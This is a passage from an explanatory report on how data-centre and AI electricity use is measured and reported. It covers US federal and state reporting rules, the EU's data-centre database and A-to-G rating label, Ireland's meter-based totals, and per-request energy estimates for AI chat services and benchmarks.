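EIA has not announced any question that separates AI from other computing. The November notice has no itemised list of questions, according to Voltgrid News, and the topics in the pilots don't include electricity used for AI. But if the pilot topic "server metrics" includes the number or power of servers with accelerators, analysts could estimate AI's share from hardware instead of from shipment forecasts. The classification of data-centre types, another pilot topic, could also help if it has a category for sites that mainly do AI work.

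Both would still be stand-ins of the kind described in the previous section. An operator could do better by metering its accelerated servers separately and reporting their annual energy use. Even this would not separate training from inference unless the operator also recorded which jobs ran on which machines. In a rented building, only the tenants could supply those records.

The survey could improve the existing models even without a question on AI. Measured totals from most large sites would show whether the national estimates by Smith and colleagues are too high or too low. PUE figures would directly test their cooling simulations. Server counts, combined with measured IT energy, would help test the laboratory's assumption about how busy inference servers are and how much power they draw when idle, the weakest in its model.

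### What utilities will have to report

Congress has sought the same total from the companies that sell the electricity. The reporting clause is in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which mainly covers permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed the Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, Congress completed it on 1 December, and the White House announced the president's signature two days later in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The Act's rules on what large data centres pay for power and grid upgrades have received more attention than its reporting clause.

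The clause is section 2114, "Collection of data on computational load entities", in the substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). Four senators drafted the text to replace all of H.R. 2347, originally an unrelated tax bill. Utilities would have to report electricity sold to data centres separately, according to a fact sheet from one of the senators, Martin Heinrich, cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). 商傳媒, summarising an article on the legal-news site JD Supra, reports that the Act requires EIA to make this change in its existing Form EIA-861. That detail is second-hand, but the form is the natural place for the change.

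Utilities already report their annual electricity sales, revenue from those sales and customer numbers on Form EIA-861. They break these figures down by state and by type of customer (residential, commercial, industrial or transport). A separate category would take data centres out of the commercial category, where most of them are now counted.

It could also show what data centres pay, but only if EIA asks for revenue as well as sales in the new category, as it does for the existing ones. Suppose a utility sold 1,000,000 MWh to data centres for $70 million. The average price would be $70 per MWh, or 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and anyone could compare that with what the utility's households pay. A lower average price for data centres would not by itself prove that households subsidise them, since large customers who take power at high voltage cost less to serve per kilowatt-hour.

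The term "computational load" could cover more than data centres in the usual sense, including cryptocurrency mines. The Congressional Research Service says the estimate of 176 TWh for 2023 excludes cryptocurrency. If utilities include miners, their total will be higher than the modelled estimate even if both are right. A journalist comparing the two could mistake the difference in definition for sudden growth.

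After EIA revises the form, each utility will also need time to work out which of its customers are data centres. If the new category first applied to 2027 data, EIA would probably publish the results in 2028.

### What each form would capture

The two forms measure electricity at different points, and on-site generation causes the biggest difference between their figures. If the campus that uses 736 GWh a year got 30% of it, about 221 GWh, from gas turbines on its own land, the utility would report sales of 515 GWh. The data centre would report all 736 GWh, provided EIA keeps the pilots' question about on-site generation. If EIA asked only for purchases, neither form would count the turbines' output.

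| | Form EIA-872, as proposed | Utility reports under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bought from a utility | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity generated on site | Yes, if EIA asks for it | No, unless a utility buys and resells it |
| Sites below 1 MW of IT capacity | No | Possibly, if the utility identifies them |
| Server hall inside an office building | Yes, if it is clearly delineated and large enough | Only if it has its own meter or account |
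| Cooling and electrical losses | Included, and separable if EIA asks for PUE | Included, but not separable |
| AI as a separate quantity | No such question announced | No |
| Geographic detail | National statistics | By utility and state, if EIA follows its usual practice |

On-site generation will matter more if developers build their own power plants as planned. A national total based only on utility sales could then level off while data centres' actual consumption kept rising. Form EIA-860 would include some of the missing generation, but it has covered only plants connected to the grid. A data centre that ran entirely on its own turbines would appear in neither the utility reports nor that form, so Form EIA-872 would be the only one of the three that could record its electricity use.

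With both forms, EIA could compare the electricity that data centres in a state report buying with the amount utilities report selling to them. The two totals should roughly match, and a large gap would point to missing respondents, misclassified customers or different definitions. If EIA publishes only national figures from the facility survey, outsiders could make this comparison only at the national level.

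Both forms cover annual energy use in a past year, so neither would give a grid operator the forecasts it needs of each site's peak demand. EIA also plans to collect the facility data under a 2018 confidentiality law that allows identifiable answers to be used only for statistical purposes. A utility could not get a developer's form from EIA to check whether that developer's earlier sites had ever reached the load requested for them.

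### State laws

State disclosure laws that apply to data centres mostly serve purposes other than measuring annual electricity use. One of the most direct is Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025. It requires customers seeking a new connection of 75 MW or more to tell the utility about their on-site backup generation and whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. This information helps the utility spot duplicate requests, but it describes a planned site, not the electricity an existing one uses.

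Texas also requires some cryptocurrency miners to register with its utility commission. A 2023 law, Senate Bill 1929, covers miners in the ERCOT region that need more than 75 MW and can interrupt at least a tenth of their peak load. An AI data centre of the same size doesn't have to register under that law, even though its effect on the grid may be just as large.

California's Senate Bill 253, from 2023, covers data centres through the companies that own them. It requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their greenhouse-gas emissions, including those from purchased electricity. The first reports are due in 2026. Most big technology companies exceed the revenue threshold, but they report tonnes of carbon dioxide for the whole company. Converting that total into kilowatt-hours for one data centre would require the emissions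 rate of each power supply and each site's share of the electricity.

Several state legislatures have considered more specific rules. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes California's Assembly Bill 1577, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would have the state's Energy Commission set up a reporting process for data-centre owners. The commission has an immediate use for such data in the energy policy report it prepares every two years.

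Some state proposals cover much more than electricity. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* notes that a federal electricity survey would leave out things such as water use and emissions. One bill in Caltech's collection would require operators to report the effluents they discharge off-site and all their water-quality permits. If states adopt such rules separately, an operator with sites in ten states could face ten different thresholds and definitions of a data centre, and the resulting totals would not be comparable unless the states agreed on a common form.

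## What must data centres in Europe report, and what have the reports shown?

Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of all but the smallest data centres to report their energy and water use to a European database every year, using a common form. Only about a third of the required sites reported in the first round, and the database can't yet provide a reliable total for Europe. Ireland's national figure is much more complete because its statistics office adds up meter readings instead of asking operators.

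### Who has to report

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU adopted in September 2023, requires member states to make data-centre owners and operators publish information on their energy performance, apart from trade secrets. Six months later, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set out the details in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which covers data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT equipment. A 500 kW site running at 70% of that load with a PUE of 1.5 uses about 4.6 GWh a year, half as much as the smallest sites in the proposed US survey.

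Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024. Since then the deadline has been 15 May each year, and each report covers the previous calendar year. If a member state runs its own reporting scheme, the data reaches the European database through that scheme.

The European threshold, unlike EIA's proposed one, depends on the equipment already in the building. A new data centre designed for 50 MW that holds only 0.4 MW of servers would not yet have to report. An operator that can't determine its installed IT power may instead report the maximum load that the site's power and cooling systems can handle. With 2 MW of servers, the same building could therefore appear in the database as either 2 MW or 50 MW. The operator has to say which measure it used, but the published national totals combine the two.

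The operator of each data centre on a campus files a separate report. Three neighbouring data centres of 400 kW each would therefore be exempt, unless they count as one data centre spread over several buildings.

### The indicators and their formulas

Most of the indicators depend on two measurements, total energy and IT energy. Operators measure total energy where it enters the data centre, including the output of backup generators and any fuel used for cooling. They measure IT energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed equipment that keeps servers running through a power cut. Because the total covers every supply to the site, it should include electricity from an on-site power plant, which a utility's sales figures leave out.

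The Commission calculates four ratios from the reports. The last column shows them for a data centre that uses 12 GWh a year, of which 10 GWh goes to IT equipment. It takes in 4,000 cubic metres of water and supplies 1.2 GWh of heat to its neighbours, and 9.6 GWh of its energy counts as renewable.

| Indicator | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy ÷ IT energy | 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 |
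| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Water input in m³ ÷ IT energy in MWh | 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4 |
| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | Heat reused outside the site ÷ total energy | 1.2 ÷ 12 = 10% |
| Renewable energy factor (REF) | Renewable energy ÷ total energy | 9.6 ÷ 12 = 80% |

Operators also report the site's floor area, the temperature of its waste heat, the local climate, the battery capacity they offer to the grid, and the computing and storage capacity of their equipment. None of these fields separates AI from other computing. A different law, the AI Act, sets the EU's duties for developers of AI models.

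The database publishes totals and averages for each member state and for the EU, while the figures for individual sites stay confidential. The Commission weights its averages by total energy use, so dividing a country's total energy by its published PUE slightly underestimates its IT energy. Suppose a country has one site that uses 120 GWh with a PUE of 1.2 and another that uses 20 GWh with a PUE of 2.0. The published average would be 1.31, but the two sites together use 140 GWh to supply 110 GWh of IT energy, a ratio of 1.27. Using the published average would therefore underestimate IT energy by about 3%.

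### What the first rounds showed

In July 2025 the Commission published *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, in which the research organisations AIT and Borderstep and the consultancy EY analysed the first round of reports. About 770 facilities had reported, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. That was roughly 36% of the eligible sites, which the analysts estimated at more than 2,000.

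A third of the sites may use more or less than a third of the electricity, since one campus with 100 MW of IT capacity can use as much as 160 sites at the threshold. In the first round, the regulation also let operators omit total energy, IT energy, water, waste heat and renewable energy for technical reasons, so the 770 facilities could include some whose operators did not report how much electricity they used.

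The 87% in the International Institute of Refrigeration's title is the average renewable share, which includes energy that operators matched with purchased certificates. It doesn't mean that renewable sources supplied 87% of the power the buildings used. According to Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026), only 1.9% of data centres' waste heat was reused. Operators with good meters and good results probably had less reason to avoid reporting, so the true European averages may well be worse than the reported ones.

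It isn't clear whether participation has improved. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, cites a Commission official who said that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so in 2026. But about 770 data centres reported in the first round, and more were required to. If the official meant half of those 770, participation has fallen to about 385 sites; if half of all eligible sites, it has risen to more than 1,000. The Commission runs an online dashboard of aggregated results, but in spring 2026 the only detailed analysis it listed was of the 2024 round.

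The reports have problems with accuracy as well as coverage. The Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres and studies the industry, told the Commission that operators were using different metrics for the computing capacity of their servers. It recommended that they state which metric they use, and use the same one for all servers of a given type. It also said it was unworkable to require owners of multi-tenant data centres to collect figures on computing capacity and data traffic from their customers. The Commission later proposed dropping the traffic indicators. It also wants the database to run automatic checks and warn users about likely errors. National authorities can check the reports, but operators don't need an independent audit.

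Estimates of Europe's total consumption therefore still come from models. The European Commission's *Data centres energy hungry challenge* (2025) puts EU data centres' electricity use at 70 TWh in 2024, rising towards 115 TWh by 2030. Mereu gives nearly the same figures, 68 and 114 TWh, and also a projection that data centres will use 3.2% of the EU's electricity in 2030. The 114 TWh and the 3.2% are hard to reconcile, because together they imply total EU electricity use of about 3,560 TWh, far more than today's. The 2024 regulation takes the 3.2% from a Commission paper of March 2021, before the AI boom, and the figure still appeared in news stories in September 2026.

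### From a database to an A-to-G label

The Commission next plans to turn each site's report into a public label. It published a first draft of the rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), in March 2026 and a revised draft on 2 July. Under both drafts, PUE and water use each get a grade from A to G. The March draft leaves a combined score for a later review, and so does the July draft, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Mereu, however, describes a single grade based on five metrics.

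The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) sets PUE classes from A (1.15 or less), B (up to 1.25) and C (up to 1.35) through to G (above 1.90). For water, A means at most 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy and G means more than 1 litre. The July draft kept these scales. The label also gives ungraded information on energy sources, support for new generating capacity, grid flexibility and readiness to reuse waste heat.

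Operators report by 15 May, and member states have until 15 August to check the reports. The database then generates the labels automatically, so operators don't apply for them. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, and each is valid for a year. Anyone can ask to see one. Sites below 500 kW and sites still under construction may take part voluntarily, while data centres that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt. A site under construction reports the performance it expects after two years of operation, so its first label would show a forecast.

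The July draft also changed what goes into the PUE. Operators would measure IT energy at the server racks, closer to the computers than before. Based on the formula, this seems likely to worsen PUE values, although Linklaters expects it to improve them. If a site uses 120 GWh and measures 100 GWh at its uninterruptible power supplies, but 2 GWh of that is lost on the way to the racks, moving the measurement alone would raise its PUE from 1.20 to 1.22. The draft would separately let operators subtract the energy they use to raise waste heat to a useful temperature, which would lower the PUE of sites that supply heat to their neighbours. Both changes make the new figures harder to compare with those of the first rounds.

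On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted the regulation and published it as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Some news reports called it a proposal because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, could still block it. They had two months to do so, according to the Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), so the period ended around 21 November unless they objected or asked for more time. The regulation takes effect 20 days after it appears in the EU's *Official Journal*.

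The technology industry objects that the grades ignore climate. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, a statement from the trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) points out that a site in southern Spain has to meet the same criteria as one in Finland. An explanatory document will put each PUE in the context of the local weather, but it won't change the grade. The complaint is fair if the label is meant to show how well an operator runs its site. It matters less to a customer choosing where to put servers, because the Spanish site does need more electricity for cooling. The database already collects the climate data, so the Commission could publish a climate-adjusted figure next to the grade.

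CCIA Europe's other complaint concerns the trade-off between water and electricity. Evaporating water is an efficient way to cool a building, so an operator that tries to improve its water grade may use more energy. Having two separate grades at least lets readers see this trade-off.

The quality of the data will matter more if the EU sets binding limits. According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a consultation on minimum standards runs until 14 December 2026, and a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027. Mereu reports that the ideas under discussion include a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030. DIGITALEUROPE, another industry association, argues in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) that such standards are premature without a robust baseline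 from several years of reports. The low response rate supports this argument, although the industry has an interest in delay and is partly responsible for the low rate.

### What counts as renewable

A data centre can raise its renewable share by generating its own power, by signing a contract with a wind or solar farm, or by buying guarantees of origin. A guarantee of origin is a certificate that a producer somewhere generated one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. Its owner can sell it separately from the electricity.

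The July draft has a lenient rule and a strict one. Under the lenient rule, the certificates can come from any bidding zone (an area with a single wholesale electricity price) that has a grid connection to the data centre's own zone. The March draft had required them to come from the data centre's own zone. The certificates also don't have to match the hours when the data centre uses power. The strict rule requires matching in time and new generating capacity, but it applies only to a separate indicator on the label.

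A data centre that draws a steady 10 MW uses 87.6 GWh a year. If it buys certificates for that much solar power, its renewable share under the lenient rule is 100%, even if gas and coal plants supply it every night. With hourly matching, those certificates could cover at most about half of its consumption, because solar panels produce power during only about half the hours of the year. Mereu, citing *EUobserver*, calls the lenient rule a loophole. The strict indicator partly addresses this criticism, but only for readers who notice that the label has two figures for renewable energy and know which one to trust.

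The July draft also added a low-emission factor that counts nuclear power as well as renewables. A French data centre running mostly on nuclear electricity could then score high on this factor while reporting a low renewable share.

### Efficient buildings with idle servers

The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) accepts that the simplified label should suit most operators, but objects that the label does not address the efficiency of IT equipment. PUE doesn't measure that efficiency because it counts all IT energy as useful.

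Suppose two data centres do the same amount of computing, and each of their servers draws 500 W when busy and 200 W when idle.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of time busy | 20% | 50% |
| Average power per server | 260 W | 350 W |
| IT load | 2.6 MW | 1.4 MW |
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Energy class | A | C |
| Electricity per year | 26.2 GWh | 15.9 GWh |

Both sites do the same amount of work, with an average of 2,000 servers busy at each. Site B uses 39% less electricity but gets the worse grade, so a company that chose its data centre by the label would pick the more wasteful site A. Idle servers and their share of the cooling at site A use about 16.1 GWh a year, slightly more than site B uses in total.

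A fair measure of IT efficiency would have to allow for the spare servers that operators need, and it would need a common unit of computing work. The units now in use differ between ordinary servers and those with AI chips.

The European Commission says it chose the label's indicators from data that operators already report, so that the label would add no work for companies or governments, and that it took account of trade secrets. It could add indicators for IT equipment later. Under the July draft, the first review is due by the end of 2028.

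This reasoning explains why the label lacks a good measure of computing efficiency, but not why it has no measure of IT use at all. Operators already report the capacity of their servers, though for older equipment and tenants' machines the data are incomplete, as Uptime's own comments from 2025 suggest. They also report IT energy and installed IT power. From these two figures the Commission could calculate how hard the equipment runs on average:

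average load = IT energy ÷ (installed IT power × 8,760 hours)

If the servers' nominal power is 500 W, the result is 52% for site A and 70% for site B. This measure is rough, because an idle server still counts as partly loaded and manufacturers often rate equipment above the power it draws. It would still identify site A as a place to look for waste, and operators would not have to report any additional data.

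### Ireland's meter readings

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes how much electricity data centres use. It obtains meter readings from ESB Networks, the country's distribution network operator, then identifies the meters that belong to data centres and adds up their consumption. By this count, data centres used nearly 7 TWh in 2024, or 22% of all metered electricity in Ireland. Their share was 21% in 2023 and 5% in 2015.

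That is an average draw of about 800 MW, and roughly a tenth of the Commission's estimate for the whole EU. This demand helps explain why Ireland has special rules for connecting data centres to the grid.

The CSO calculates data centres' electricity use from meter readings, without relying on a questionnaire. Suppliers need the meters for billing, so the total includes operators that ignore the European database, and it can't fall just because fewer companies report. The CSO uses the same source for other customers, which makes the 22% more reliable than a percentage that divides a modelled estimate by an official total. The readings are frequent enough for quarterly figures, which can show when growth speeds up or slows down.

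Like the sales figures that US utilities will report, a meter-based count can miss electricity generated on site and server rooms that share an office's meter. Meter readings also can't separate the electricity used for cooling from that used for computing, or show how much water a site uses. Ireland, like other countries, needs the European reports for that information.

The two sources are most useful together. The European database publishes the total energy use of the reporting sites in each member state. If that total were 4.2 TWh for Ireland in a year when the CSO counted 7 TWh, the reporting sites would account for about 60% of consumption, assuming both sources used the same definitions. Analysts could then judge how much weight to give the reported averages. Countries without a metered total can count the sites that failed to report but can only estimate how much electricity those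 sites used.

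## How is the energy of an AI request measured, and why do the figures differ?

Researchers estimate the energy of an AI request by dividing the energy that a group of machines used over some period by the work those machines did. They cannot meter a single request because a server processes many at once. Published figures differ mainly because researchers count different equipment and divide by different units of work. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, lists 33 for a short chat answer. These range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100, even after an adjustment for the equipment they count.

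### The steps of a measurement

1. Choose the unit of work. It can be a token (the word fragment in which a language model reads and writes), a request or a completed task.
2. Fix the workload, meaning the prompts, the permitted length of the answers and the number of requests the server handles at once.
3. Meter the accelerators. GPUs have built-in power sensors that software can read.
4. Add the processors, memory and fans in the same servers.
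5. Add the reserve machines that the operator keeps running for busy hours and breakdowns.
6. Multiply by PUE.
7. Divide by the units of work completed in the same period.

Suppose a server with eight GPUs draws 8 kW, including 5.6 kW for the GPUs. It generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, and an answer has 500 tokens. Idle reserve machines add 10% to the electricity use, and the PUE is 1.1.

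| Equipment counted | Power per working server | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | 5.6 kW | 0.078 Wh |
| Whole server | 8.0 kW | 0.111 Wh |
| Server and its share of idle machines | 8.8 kW | 0.122 Wh |
| The same, with cooling and losses | 9.7 kW | 0.134 Wh |

All four figures are correct for the same answer, and the highest is 1.7 times the lowest. Few researchers calculate the figure in the last row. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that give an energy value, five have no stated boundary. The other 127 all include the accelerators, and 112 include the rest of the server, but only one fully counts idle machines.

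Some analysts use the accelerator chips' rated maximum power instead of metering them. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, compared the two methods and found that using rated power nearly always overestimates energy use, in the worst case by a factor of 4.1.

The unit of measurement matters as much as the equipment. Energy per token makes a wordy model look efficient because it leaves out how many tokens the model writes. Chung and colleagues found that one model's answers were on average 36% longer than another's. Energy per request reflects that difference, but not whether the answer was useful. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) calculated energy per correct answer. Among models that scored above 80% on a set of competition maths problems, it ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and hardware.

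### Serving many requests at once

To write a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, from its memory. If the server handles a batch of requests together, the GPU can read the parameters once and write a token for every request in the batch. The requests then share most of the cost. The effect on the 8 kW server is large:

- At 10,000 tokens a second, each token takes 8,000 W ÷ 10,000 = 0.8 joules, and a 500-token answer takes 400 joules. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the answer uses about 0.11 Wh.
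- At 1,000 tokens a second, each token takes 8 joules and the same answer uses about 1.1 Wh.

A real server draws less power when it has less to do, so the penalty is usually smaller than tenfold. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 openly available models in 1,858 configurations and found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, but each user waits longer for the next token. An operator that promises fast replies therefore uses more electricity for the same answers. The same question probably also uses more energy at four in the morning than at noon, unless the operator moves idle machines to other work.

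Outsiders don't know how full a company's batches are, and a wrong guess can cause a larger error than anything else in an estimate. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), Microsoft researchers modelled large, well-run services and got a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They concluded that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they were based on conditions unlike those in production. Microsoft sells AI services and has an interest in low figures, but the benchmark measurements of batching also support lower figures.

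### Google's figure for Gemini

The most detailed company figure comes from Google, where Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the text prompts that people send to the company's Gemini assistant. They listed every model behind the app, including small ones that only classify prompts or route them, and identified the machines that ran each model. For each hour, they multiplied the power measured at the machines' power supplies by the time the machines were assigned to the model, busy or not, and by the PUE of the campus. Then they divided by the number of prompts:

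energy per prompt = sum over machines and hours of (power × assigned time × PUE) ÷ number of prompts

For May 2025 the result was a median of 0.24 Wh.

| Component | Energy per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory at work | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle reserve machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated that a typical benchmark would have reported only 0.10 Wh for the same service. This figure covers only the accelerators, and only in the tenth of Google's data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Including accelerators across the whole fleet raises it to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.4, and adding the remaining equipment multiplies it by another 1.7.

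Adjusting a narrow figure for missing equipment can still leave it too low. Bahi multiplies accelerator-only estimates by 1.72 to account for that equipment. When tested on Google's narrow figure, this method gave 0.17 Wh, well short of Google's broader figure of 0.24 Wh, because the factor doesn't correct for how busy the machines were.

Google's figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through changes to the models, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. A per-request figure is therefore of little use without a date, and the May 2025 figure is now a year and a half old.

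### Objections to the median

To find Google's median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues calculate an average for each model, rank the models from lowest to highest, and add up the models' prompts in that order until they reach half of the total. The published figure is the average for the model at that point, not the middle value of a list of individual prompts.

Suppose an assistant runs on three models:

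| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 0.2 Wh |
| Standard | 30% | 0.5 Wh |
| Heavy | 10% | 5.0 Wh |

The median by Google's method is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 0.77 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give about a quarter of the electricity the service used. The median can also rise sharply when total energy barely changes. If the light model's share of prompts fell from 60% to 49% and the standard model handled the difference, the median would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 Wh, while total energy would rise by only 4%.

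Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, which would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user. The median suits a user wondering about one question, but a planner needs the mean because total electricity use includes those energy-intensive prompts. Google has published neither the mean nor the number of prompts, so nobody outside the company can calculate the total.

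The figure also excludes outside networks, users' own devices, and training, which Elsworth and colleagues leave to future work. Including training means spreading its energy over all the requests a model will ever answer. Training one large model took an estimated 50 GWh, as mentioned earlier. If that model answered a billion requests a day for a year, training would add 0.14 Wh to each request. At 100 million requests a day, it would add 1.4 Wh, far more than the answer itself uses. The share depends on how many requests the model ends up answering, which nobody knows when it is released.

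Adding only the final training run to the energy figure for a request would still leave out most of the computing that goes into developing a model. Companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on that run, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI. With a share of that development included, Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh.

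Water figures also depend on what is counted. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, or five drops, covers cooling at the data centre. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that the amount is far higher if it includes the water power plants use to generate the electricity.

### Other companies and outside estimates

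OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain how the figure was measured or what equipment it covered, so it could describe the accelerators alone or the whole data centre. The figure is close to Google's, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI's is described as an average and Google's is a median. In the three-model example above, those two statistics differ by a factor of almost four for the same service.

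The French developer Mistral AI published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025, prepared with a consultancy and France's environment agency. The assessment reports 1.14 grams of carbon-dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer, but gives no figure for energy. The emissions can't be converted into electricity use without knowing the carbon intensity of the power supply. At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 2024 average for the grids Google uses, 1.14 grams would correspond to 3.3 Wh. At 94 grams, Google's figure after its purchases of clean energy, it would be 12 Wh. Both estimates would be too high if part of the emissions came from manufacturing the hardware, as one would expect in a life-cycle assessment.

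Outside researchers estimate energy use from the computing a model needs, rather than from metered electricity. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much computing a ChatGPT answer requires and converted that into electricity. It assumed that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, used about 100 billion active parameters per token and ran on Nvidia H100 chips. The result was about 0.3 Wh per answer, a tenth of an earlier, widely quoted estimate. OpenAI has not confirmed the model's size, so the main input is also an estimate.

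Bahi compared five energy figures for either the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini or a generic service of similar size. One is Google's measurement, one is OpenAI's statement, and three come from separate modelling groups. They range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, which is reasonable evidence that a short text answer from a big, busy service in 2025 used a few tenths of a watt-hour. OpenAI's statement adds little to this evidence because nobody can tell what its 0.34 Wh includes.

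### What the public benchmarks hold fixed

Researchers can measure a model's energy use themselves if its developer has released the parameters. Three public benchmarks set rules for these measurements so that results for different models or machines are comparable.

| | ML.ENERGY | AI Energy Score | MLPerf Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | University of Michigan | A project hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for open models | MLCommons, an industry consortium |
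| Holds fixed | Sets of requests, serving software, a fully busy server | Tasks and one type of chip, the H100; one request at a time | Tasks and the accuracy a system must reach |
| Lets vary | GPU type, batch size, length of answers | The model | The whole machine and its software |
| Counts | GPUs | GPUs | The whole system |
| Leaves out | Rest of the server, idle reserve, cooling | The same, and the savings from batching | Idle reserve, cooling of the building |

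ML.ENERGY is the closest of the three to a real service. Chung and colleagues send the server more requests than it can handle and wait until its batch is full. They ignore the start and the end of the run, when the server is partly empty, and calculate:

energy per request = (energy in the full period ÷ tokens written in that period) × average tokens per answer

The result is for a server that is always busy. Production servers sometimes run at half capacity, so the real energy per request is higher, even without counting cooling. The benchmark also can't cover the models most people use. According to the University of Michigan (2026), companies can run the software on their own private models, but outsiders can't use it to measure a proprietary model in someone else's data centre.

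The AI Energy Score gives models one to five stars. Hugging Face says it runs every official test on the same chip to get "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The watt-hour figures are less realistic because the tests handle one request at a time. The GPU then reads all of the model's parameters to serve one user, which Elsworth and colleagues expect to raise the energy per prompt. In a post on OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, Hugging Face likewise notes that batching would make them more efficient in practice. Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold gap between two measurement projects' results for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, at roughly 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt.

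*MLPerf Power* (2024) describes a method, developed by 20 organisations, for measuring the energy use of systems ranging from tiny battery-powered devices to data-centre systems. It has the widest boundary of the three, but few companies use it. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports only two power submissions in the September 2025 round, one of them from Lenovo for a data-centre system. Companies also choose what to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia, AMD and Intel each submitted different configurations, models and scenarios to the April 2026 round, which makes even their speed results only partly comparable. Results from a few machines tuned for a competition are also a poor guide to the energy use of the average server.

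The benchmarks are better at ranking models by energy use than at predicting watt-hours. Yang and Armour tested 86 open models on six kinds of hardware, from a desktop graphics card to an eight-GPU server. The same model could use more than twice as much energy on one machine as on another, but the models' ranking by energy use hardly changed. A company could therefore use a benchmark to choose the more efficient of two models even if its chips differ from the testers'.

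Most of the models that Yang and Armour tested used several times more energy than an alternative that scored at least as well. In the most extreme case, one model with its reasoning mode on used 27 times as much energy as another without it and scored slightly lower. Token counts were an unreliable substitute for measuring energy, since they put 18% to 24% of the pairs in the wrong order.

### Estimating models that nobody can meter

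Users have no comparable ranking for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released a method called CLEER to estimate these differences. Its researchers ran more than 2,400 tests on open models with different chips and batch sizes. They then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, and estimated its energy use from their measurements.

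By this method, the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task more than 30-fold, and the companies' largest models use nearly four times as much as their light ones. Price is a fair guide to energy use, but in about one comparison in five, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy.

The matching is the weak point. A closed model might respond quickly because it is small or because its owner runs it in small batches on many chips, and these imply very different energy use. The estimates for Gemini start from Google's disclosure, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation of either.

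By default, Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens, so its results don't reflect the difference between terse and wordy models. It also defaults to the national average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.45, which, according to Smith and colleagues' figures, overstates AI servers' electricity use by about 27%.

### Long answers

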